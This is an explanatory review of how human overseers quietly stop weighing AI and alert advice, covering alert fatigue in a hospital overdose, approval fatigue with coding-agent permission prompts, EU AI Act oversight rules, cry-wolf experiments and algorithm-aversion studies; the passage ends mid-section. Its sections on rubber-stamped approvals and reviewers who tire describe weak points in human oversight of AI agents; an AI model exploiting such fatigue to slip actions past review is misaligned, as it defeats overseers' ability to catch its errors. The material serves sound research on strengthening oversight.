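# When People Quietly Stop Using AI Advice: Evidence, Effects on Oversight, and Signs That Reveal It

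## What it means to disengage from AI advice without anyone noticing

Many organisations that use AI systems leave the final decision to a person. A radiologist reads a scan with the software's prediction beside it, a loan officer can set aside a credit score, and a programmer approves a command before an AI agent runs it. This safeguard works only while the person weighs the system's output. Disengagement means no longer weighing that output when deciding, whether by ignoring it or by approving it unread. It is silent when the person does not report it and the organisation's usual records do not show it.

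In 2013 a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco ordered an antibiotic for a 16-year-old boy. She thought the dose field on her screen was in milligrams, but it was in milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied her figure by the boy's weight and increased the order from one tablet to 39. An alert warned her of an overdose. She clicked out of it, and the pharmacist clicked out of a second alert. Robert Wachter recounts this in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, a talk about his own hospital. A robot dispensed the tablets and a nurse gave them to the boy. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, according to EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, but he lived.

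The file looked in order. On paper, a doctor and a pharmacist had each seen a warning and decided to go ahead with the order. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter in Wachter's book on hospital computing, *The Digital Doctor*, explains that UCSF required a pharmacist to approve every order a doctor signed electronically before it went to the nurse. By Wachter's account, the doctor had taken the alert for another meaningless one. At the time, UCSF's doctors were getting 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000.

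A simple dose check was enough to produce the warning, without AI in the modern sense. That distinction matters less than it might seem, because the person at the screen can clear an alert with the same click whatever produced it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) defines a decision-support alert as a message that software generates from a rule, an order, a documentation event or a predictive model.

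### The vocabulary

An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI system's output and who has the power to reject it. Overriding means deciding against a recommendation, or dismissing an alert to carry on. People override for good reasons as well as bad ones. Someone who reads a warning, disagrees and goes ahead has overridden it without disengaging. Someone who dismisses the warning before reading it has also disengaged, but the log entries for the two cases can be identical.

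Software that requires users to give a reason does not necessarily reveal their disengagement. A doctor told EyeWorld about a recurring message that could be dismissed only with a written justification, so the doctor always typed "Benefit outweighs risk". Each entry would look like a clinical judgement to an auditor.

People sometimes disengage from AI advice without noticing it themselves. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described staying busy in an exchange with an AI without reasoning about its content, and some accounts indicated that their oversight had slackened without their noticing at the time. Asking people whether they still pay attention will therefore miss some cases.

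In earlier research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it (*Humans and Automation*, 1997). The disuse that matters for oversight is neglect of an automated aid that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley commonly attributed disuse to false alarms, which often occurred because whoever set the alarm's threshold had not considered how rare the danger was. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues summarized the research as showing that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

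Alert fatigue is one of several other terms for how people arrive at misuse or disuse. It means that people respond less to warnings as the warnings become more numerous, more repetitive or more often false. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, points out in its primer that most alerts have no clinical importance and that clinicians should ignore them, but that clinicians then ignore the critical ones as well. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues called the concept poorly defined and separated two mechanisms that it might cover: overload from the amount and complexity of the work, and desensitisation to one alert that keeps coming back.

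Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to prefer human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, especially after they see the algorithm err. Experiments from 2015 popularised the term. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

People can lose interest in good AI advice, so a better model would not by itself keep them engaged. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that people's acceptance of recommendations declined even when every recommendation was appropriate, and attributes this to the effort of evaluating each one.

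### How far advice moves a person

Where the decision is a number, experimenters can measure the influence of advice with a fraction, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, sees an AI prediction of 60%, and settles on 30%. The radiologist has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's prediction, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 0.5 means the person split the difference, and 1 means the person adopted the advice outright. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also requires an estimate made before the advice arrives, which people rarely record in ordinary work.

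Giving AI advice a low weight is a mistake only if a higher weight would have produced better estimates. If neither the person nor the AI tends to estimate too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight on the advice that minimises the average squared error is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A person whose estimates typically miss by 10 points, with an AI whose estimates miss by 5, should give the advice a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8. In this example, the best weight is higher if the two tend to make the same errors. At a correlation of 0.5 between their errors it reaches 1, and the person's own estimate adds nothing.

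*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

Those radiologists gave the advice the wrong weight, which is different from not considering it. A weight of zero on a single case could mean that a person studied the advice and rejected it, or that they never looked at it. A weight of 1 is just as ambiguous.

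### When disregard is a mistake

Many decisions involve accepting or rejecting advice rather than estimating a number. The advice can be good or bad, so there are four cases: accepting good advice, rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice, and rejecting bad advice.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Disuse (an error) |
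| **Advice is wrong** | Misuse (an error), including automation bias | Justified disregard |

Disregarding advice is an error only when the advice was right, meaning that acting on it would have improved the decision. An alert can be true but useless, as when a warning about a drug's effect on the heart appears for eye drops that barely reach the bloodstream.

When most cases call for the same response, a person who gives that response every time without weighing the cases can still score well on a simple count of correct decisions. If 5 of 100 alerts deserve action, their positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) is 5%. A clinician who dismisses all 100 unread is right 95 times and commits disuse 5 times. Similarly, if 3 of 100 actions proposed by an AI agent are harmful, a programmer who approves them all without reviewing them is right 97 times but has a catch rate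 (the share of harmful or wrong outputs that an overseer stops) of zero.

The table sorts outcomes without accounting for attention, so every cell can include both people who thought about the advice and people who did not. The difference is whether they would have responded differently to a different output. A careful overseer who rejects ten bad recommendations would have accepted a good eleventh, while a disengaged one would have rejected it too.

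Between those two cases, people deliberately choose where to direct their attention. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted how much they checked according to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and they accepted low-stakes output more readily. Much of this is sensible. For example, an eye surgeon can reasonably stop reading a class of alerts after deciding that it does not apply to eye drops, as long as the class stays the same.

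The habit of dismissing irrelevant alerts may spread to alerts that matter. One such surgeon, a Dr Rao, told EyeWorld about learning exactly where to click to dismiss irrelevant alerts, and worrying about dismissing a real drug-allergy warning the same way, though this had not yet happened. Wachter concludes that an unnecessary alert does harm even when the doctor is right to dismiss it, because it makes the doctor less likely to pay attention to the next one.

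### One click, two outcomes

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these approval prompts led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, both worry that users grow used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny.

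Dismissing a hospital alert is the same act as clicking "approve" on a permission prompt. In both cases, the software stops the work to show a possible problem, and one click clears the screen and lets the work continue. Reading carefully takes time and usually changes nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and adds that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A rate that high could come from attentive users of a well-behaved agent or from users who had stopped reading.

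Clearing a message unread has different effects depending on whose plan it interrupted. A doctor who clears a dose alert this way decides alone, and the AI system's warning can't catch the doctor's mistakes. When a programmer clears an agent's approval prompt unread, the agent's plan goes ahead and its mistakes pass without human review. In both cases, everybody assumes that one party is checking the other, but that check is wasted.

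Both kinds of disengagement occur in practice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* summarises *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) as finding that radiologists tend to disengage from AI inputs and decide alone rather than make the effort to reconcile those inputs with their own view. Reviewers of fast, high-volume agents gradually start letting the system decide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

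In the San Francisco overdose, the doctor decided alone. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse, ten months into her job, thought 39 pills seemed a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the first pill instead. The scan confirmed 39, and she gave them all. This was automation bias rather than disengagement in the strict sense, because she was still thinking about the dose but followed the computer even though the half a cup of pills in front of her was evidence that the dose was wrong.

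The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, attributes the whole chain of events to everyone's trust in the electronic record. That explanation fits the nurse but fits the doctor poorly, because a doctor who trusted the software would have had reason to heed its alert.

### What the law asks of an overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when the risks call for it. They propose judging its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. Its most demanding form requires appropriate reliance, which means intervening on wrong outputs and trusting sound ones. They also warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Disengagement can create a similar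 illusion even when people have the means.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the Commission's *Article 14* page. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely.

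Point 4(b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. The Act calls this automation bias, which is a loose use of the term because it includes cases where no other evidence contradicts the system. Point 4(d) protects an overseer's freedom to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

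As of December 2026, these provisions do not yet apply. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

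Article 14 also includes a warning against relying too much on AI, but none against relying on it too little. A doctor who reads every alert before dismissing it and a doctor who dismisses them all unread would both appear to be using the freedom in point 4(d). The requirement in point 4(a) that overseers be able to "duly monitor" the system counts against dismissing alerts unread, but the Article sets no standard of attention that a hospital or an inspector could use to tell the two doctors apart.

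## Theory: why people tune out, and why they do not come back

People who dismiss most alerts may have learned from experience that most are false. Even an accurate detector can produce more false alerts than true ones, because the danger it is meant to detect is rare.

### Why accurate detectors give mostly false alerts

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore raises 90 true alerts and, from the 9,900 harmless cases, 990 false ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 8%.

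This figure depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. The detector is equally accurate in every row of this table:

| Harmful cases in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 500 |

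A developer who tests the detector on a sample where half the cases are harmful will find that 90% of its alerts are true. A hospital where 1% of cases are harmful will find that only 8% of the alerts are true, and both will have measured correctly. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba's *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) applies the same reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even from a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate.

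Someone who cannot tell the true alerts from the false ones has to treat them all alike. Responding to all of them is worthwhile when:

positive predictive value > cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of a missed danger)

At a base rate of 1%, the example detector gives 11 false alerts for each true one, so responding is worthwhile if missing a real danger is worse than responding needlessly 11 times. That is clearly true for a warning of a fatal overdose, but it may not be for a reminder about an incomplete form. Clinicians may also weigh this differently from the organisation, because they lose time to false alerts while patients suffer the harm from missed dangers.

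Counting only correct decisions leaves out these consequences and makes ignoring the detector (9,900 right) look better than following it (9,000 right). In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) accept that ignoring alarms can be rational, but not safe, when people cannot check them.

### The trade-off between false alarms and misses

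Designers can reduce false alerts by requiring stronger evidence before a detector raises one, but the detector will then miss more real dangers. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off with two numbers. In the theory's standard form, the detector gives each case a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful cases form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

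The first number, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and measures how well the detector separates harmful cases from harmless ones. In the theory, d′ is also called sensitivity, but it is different from the hit rate, which is the percentage of harmful cases flagged. The second number, c, is the response criterion, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves.

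d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Manzey and his co-authors used an alarm with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4 in their experiments. The z values of these rates are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29. The negative c means the threshold is low, so the alarm goes off readily.

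The detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity is much better, with a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If its designer raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless cases trigger an alert, and d′ stays the same, the hit rate drops to 59%. Among 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, the detector then raises 59 true alerts and 99 false ones. About 37% of its alerts are true, but it misses 41 of the 100 harmful cases instead of 10. For three in four alerts to be true, it would have to miss about 70.

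Only a higher d′ reduces both kinds of error at once. But Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that most warnings can be false even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict.

Researchers can also calculate d′ and c for a human overseer to help distinguish someone who has become reluctant to object from someone who no longer tells good outputs from bad.

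### The cry-wolf effect

People who experience many false alarms often respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In the laboratory, the effect is often only partial. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of them or none.

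Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell which alarms are true. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who ignores them all. The matcher also misses three-quarters of the real dangers. However, the matcher could look like a careful overseer in a log, because they accept some alarms and reject others, even though they choose at random.

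Manzey and his co-authors found a more even split between strategies. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers as faulty. The students had no way to check an alarm. The researchers varied the base rate of faults so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, and told the students the real figures after a practice session. Students earned two points for a correct response to the alarm system and lost two for a wrong one.

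By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered virtually all. The scoring made ignoring every alarm the best policy whenever fewer than half were true, and doing so also left more time for the arithmetic.

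In the second experiment, 80 new students could check alarms against accurate data. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. None of the students whose alarms were mostly false ignored 90% of them, and most students checked nearly every alarm even when nine in ten were false. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less got less arithmetic done as a result, completing about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

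In a third experiment, checks took nearly twice as long, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Manzey and colleagues report that in a fourth, the extra workload from another task did change how people responded. The participants were students in short sessions, and their checks always gave the right answer. Even so, the results suggest that false alarms reduce attention most when people cannot check an alarm or are too busy to.

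### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

An alarm system also gives information when it is quiet. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, therefore distinguishes compliance, which is responding to an alarm as though the danger were real, from reliance, which is taking no action while the system is silent. If a coding agent asks permission only for risky commands, a programmer complies by examining each request and relies on the agent's silence by leaving the other commands unwatched.

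In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly weaken compliance, while missed dangers mainly weaken reliance. The first chemical plant experiment fits this account. Students kept trusting the system's green light when it was right at least 86% of the time, however many false alarms they had seen. When it was right only 41% of the time, two students treated more than 90% of green lights as alarms. But Manzey and his co-authors cite several other studies in which false alarms also affected reliance.

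This distinction shows a risk of making alarms stricter to win back attention. With the stricter threshold in the earlier example, the detector misses 41 of the 100 harmful cases. But harmful cases are so rare that when the detector raises no alarm, the case is still harmless 99.6% of the time. An overseer who relied on the absence of an alarm would seldom see a reason to stop relying on it.

### Air traffic controllers who did not tune out

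The cry-wolf effect has been tested outside the laboratory, in air traffic control. Controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to examine 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. They judged 47% of the alerts false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. The researchers concluded that the effect "appeared to be absent".

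They also found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared. A controller watching the radar has evidence independent of the alert, much like the students who could check their alarms. In such a job, a person who doesn't respond to an alert may have already dealt with the problem.

The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. About half of its alerts were true, a much higher share than in many other systems. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts at this type of facility were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months were false. The evidence from the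 five facilities suggests that frequent false alarms do not always cause a cry-wolf effect, but it cannot show how controllers behave when almost every alert is false.

### The learning trap

Improving an AI system will bring people back only if they find out that it has improved, and overriding its advice can prevent them from finding out. For example, a doctor who rejects a recommended biopsy may never learn whether it would have found a disease.

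*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a decision maker who supervises a machine without knowing whether its judgement is better or worse than their own. They see whether the machine was right only when they act, for example by ordering a biopsy, and otherwise leave their opinion of it unchanged. The researchers call this verification bias.

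An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose 20% of a doctor's patients have a disease, and the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of disease is at least 20%. The doctor's own judgement is right 75% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. The software is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and the doctor doesn't know which. The doctor does best to follow the software when it is more likely than not to be the 90% version, and to decide alone otherwise.

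After each biopsy, the doctor updates the odds that the software is the better version:

new odds = old odds × (chance of its output if it is better ÷ chance of its output if it is worse)

A correct output multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies them by 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Suppose the software really is the better version, and the doctor starts out 60% confident of this.

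| Case | Software advises | Doctor's own view | Decision | What the doctor sees | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Biopsy | No disease: software wrong | 27% |
| 2 | Biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing; the patient has the disease | 27% |
| 3 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | No disease: software right | 36% |
| 4 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | Disease: software right | 46% |
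| 5 | Biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing; the patient has the disease | 46% |
| 6 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | No disease: software right | 56% |

One false alarm makes the doctor stop following the software. The software's next five recommendations are all correct, but the doctor learns this about only three of them. In the other two cases, the doctor overrides the software and misses the patient's disease. After case 6 the doctor follows the software again, until more false alarms make the doctor stop.

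More experience does not settle the question. While following the software, the doctor orders a biopsy only when it recommends one, and 69% of those biopsies find disease. Each biopsy that finds disease raises the doctor's odds that the software is reliable by half, and each one that doesn't divides them by four, so confidence falls on average. Most of the software's correct advice is against biopsies for healthy patients, but the doctor never counts those cases. Once confidence drops below 50%, the doctor starts ordering biopsies on their own suspicion. Some of these show that the software was right to advise against them, and confidence recovers.

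De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends when the condition calling for action is rare enough. The decision maker keeps overruling a better machine without ever permanently rejecting it. In the example, this happens when at most about 27% of patients have the disease.

The doctor could also make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that the worse software was the better version. This could happen if more than about 70% of the patients had the disease, because most of the people the worse software flagged would really be ill, and the doctor would not see the cases it missed.

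People permanently reject a better machine only if they also give its errors too much weight. In the example, a doctor who counted each of the software's errors as more than about 2.6 errors would eventually stop following it for good. In the model, algorithm aversion can therefore turn endless hesitation into lasting disuse.

The biopsy model may understate the problem in some jobs. In the model, the doctor's own biopsies keep providing evidence about the software, but a clinician who dismisses a warning may never find out whether it was true. In that case, the model's updating rule leaves the clinician's opinion of the warnings unchanged, however much the warnings improve.

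The learning trap is a mathematical result, with no data from human subjects. It assumes that the machine's accuracy stays fixed and that people do not act just to test the machine, which is reasonable when testing it would mean an unnecessary biopsy. The strongest assumption is that people learn nothing from cases in which they do not act. When the researchers let the decision maker draw correct inferences from agreeing or disagreeing with the machine in those cases too, the decision maker always learned the truth. The same happened when the decision maker saw the outcome of every case. Real doctors sometimes discover a missed disease later.

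In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, de Véricourt says mistrust "may not be the sole reason" people systematically override algorithms. Seeing every outcome may also not be enough to make people use an algorithm. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021), online participants forecast a fund's return, decided whether to invest, and then saw the result even if they had not invested. A human managed some of the funds and an algorithm managed others, with nearly identical returns.

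Participants differed in how well they expected the algorithm to do compared with the human, and in the return they required before trusting it with their investment. Both differences helped predict who used the algorithm, and the two were uncorrelated. Showing people the outcomes of advice they rejected could correct mistaken expectations about the algorithm's performance, but it might have little effect on someone who believes an algorithm performs well and still demands more from it than from a person.

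### A reviewer who tires

Even an overseer with an accurate opinion of an AI system has limited attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. In the simulation, a coding agent proposes actions, and guard software gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a person for approval.

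With a reviewer who never tired, more escalation would seem safer. Turan first calculated costs on that basis, making it 50 times as costly to let through an action that the guard should have blocked as to interrupt the reviewer for a safe one. The cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan then gave the reviewer this reliability:

reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity)]

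Reliability is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every danger in the first 25 reviews. By the 45th review the chance is 60%, and from the 65th onward it stays at 20%. Turan tried three capacities on a set of 125 actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
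|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation because the extra requests near full escalation are mostly for actions the guard scored as low-risk, and reviewing them uses up attention before more dangerous ones arrive. Escalating too little lets some dangerous actions run without review. The peak depends on the guard's scores being informative. If they were random, escalating more would always help in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous actions.

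All of this evidence comes from simulation. Turan chose the shape of the decline without fitting it to human data, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, and chose many hard cases, so about two-thirds counted as dangerous. Real coding agents mostly propose routine commands, so 64% and 72% are not suitable targets for them. Still, if reviewing does tire people, each harmless request can make them more likely to miss the next dangerous one.

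The formula simplifies how people disengage in two ways. Reliability never recovers, although a real reviewer might return refreshed after a break. The formula also counts only the number of requests, so a hundred difficult, varied decisions lower reliability as much as the same harmless prompt shown a hundred times. Ancker and colleagues' distinction between overload and desensitisation suggests that these two cases are different problems, and telling them apart requires measurements from real approval sessions and hospital alerts.

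## Experiments on trust after people see an AI system err

In the biopsy example, a doctor in a mathematical model stopped following software after one false alarm, even though the software was better than the doctor. Psychologists have also tested how real people react when they see a machine make mistakes, and whether they react differently when a person makes them.

### Betting on a forecaster

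*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 participants bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In three studies, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model for each task used the same kinds of facts that participants saw.

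In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 361 people to four conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw in the practice round |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing, because they skipped the round |
| Human | Their own forecasts for 15 applicants, with the true results |
| Model | The model's forecasts for 15 applicants, with the true results |
| Model-and-human | Both sets of forecasts for 15 applicants, with the true results |

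All participants then chose to use either only the model's forecasts or only their own for 10 more applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile earned them $1.

The other studies varied this design. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human condition and compared three ways of paying them. Studies 3a and 3b used the airline task, with 10 practice forecasts and one paid forecast. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

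The model was more accurate than people in every study, and its advantage was largest in the airline task:

| Study | Participants | Average miss, person | Average miss, model | Fall in choosing the model after seeing both | Same fall among people who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | 361 | 26.6 percentiles | 22.1 percentiles | about 40 points | about 33 points |
| 2 (students) | 206 | 28.6 percentiles | 22.6 percentiles | no comparison group | no comparison group |
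| 3a (airlines) | 410 | 8.9 ranks | 4.5 ranks | about 13 points | about 10 points |
| 3b (airlines) | 1,036 | 8.3 ranks | 4.3 ranks | about 16 points | about 12 points |
| 4 (students) | 354 | 26.6 percentiles | 22.0 percentiles | about 24 points | about 17 points |

The last two columns compare people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model perform. Their values are approximate because they were calculated from the published test statistics.

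In all four studies with a comparison group, people who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing the human forecaster perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human, even though the human made larger errors.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better on average in the practice round. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a (p = 0.11), which had only 92 people in this group. Study 3b repeated the design with a larger sample and showed a clear difference (p = 0.002), so Study 3a was probably too small to detect a modest effect. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b partly because some similar earlier experiments had given weaker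 results.

The fall was much smaller in the airline studies, where people's errors were about twice the model's, than in Study 1. A large enough advantage for the model might eliminate the fall, but the airline studies also recruited participants online instead of in a university laboratory, which might explain some of the difference.

### A correction that went too far

Some of the loss of confidence in the model was justified. In Study 1, people who had never seen the model perform guessed that about 47% of its forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. Judging from the bonuses, the real figure was about 18%. People who had seen only the model perform guessed 28%, which was closer.

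These people had no results from their own forecasts to show them how accurate they were. They guessed that 33% of their forecasts would come within 5 percentiles of the actual result, but the real figure for participants was about 14%. Given what they believed, it was logical to bet on themselves. Their mistake was to use new evidence to reassess only the model.

That explanation does not fit people who saw both. They guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, yet they were among the least likely to choose the model. The researchers asked for these guesses after the bet, so some people may have adjusted their answers to suit their choice.

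Some of the people who rejected the model had a good reason. In Study 1, 29 of the 90 people who saw both forecasters had done at least as well as the model in the practice round of 15 forecasts. That is a small sample, but it was the only direct evidence these participants had.

Pride in one's own judgement cannot explain the whole effect, because the effect also appeared in Study 4, where people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Study 2 suggests that self-confidence contributes to it. People were least likely to choose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles earned the dollar. This easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts but left their confidence in the model about the same.

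When participants were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human. Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may have expected a human to correct an error but the model to keep making it.

The stakes were low. In Study 1, people would have earned $1.78 on average using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. A doctor or loan officer has more reason to think carefully, but also a professional reputation to defend.

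### Rejecting a forecaster or discounting advice

The bet shows which forecaster people preferred but not how strongly. Outside the laboratory, people can often combine advice with their own view, and the weight of advice measures how far they move from their initial estimate toward the advice.

The two measures can give very different pictures of the same change. If errors are independent, advice deserves a weight above 0.5 only when it is the more accurate source, so someone who reasoned consistently would bet on the model above that weight and on themselves below it. The table shows three invented people before and after they see the model make a mistake:

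| Person | Weight before | Weight after | Bet before | Bet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.55 | 0.45 | Model | Self |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.55 | Model | Model |
| Carla | 0.40 | 0 | Self | Self |

An all-or-nothing bet would record Ana as abandoning the model, although she changed her mind only slightly. It would miss Ben's much larger loss of trust and Carla, who no longer uses the advice at all and is the only one of the three who may have disengaged.

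The bet also prevented participants from combining the two forecasters' predictions, which may have been the best strategy. If the average misses in Study 1 are a fair guide to the spread of errors, and the errors were independent, the most accurate mixture would have given the model a weight of about 0.6 and outperformed either forecaster alone. Researchers have since tried letting people modify a model's forecasts, which allows this kind of compromise.

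*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared how much people used forecasting advice from human and automated advisers. It did not find that people generally used human advice more. After a bad recommendation, however, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human advisers, although they had no personal relationship with them.

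Prahl's 2018 dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, includes this experiment and uses a measure similar to the weight of advice. People therefore react more strongly to a machine's error than to a human's even when they can partly discount advice. Across three studies, Prahl found that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and that this difference grew when the automated adviser had replaced a human.

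People are often right to give advice less weight after a mistake, and those who do may still be considering it. In ordinary work, a model's forecasts may still influence someone who has rejected the model but keeps looking at them.

### Obvious mistakes and hidden ones

Trust depends on how obvious a mistake is, as well as on its size. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026), define a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. In the airline task, for example, ranking California near the bottom would be a blatant mistake, while misplacing a less familiar state by the same number of ranks would be just as wrong but harder to spot.

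They ran four experiments:

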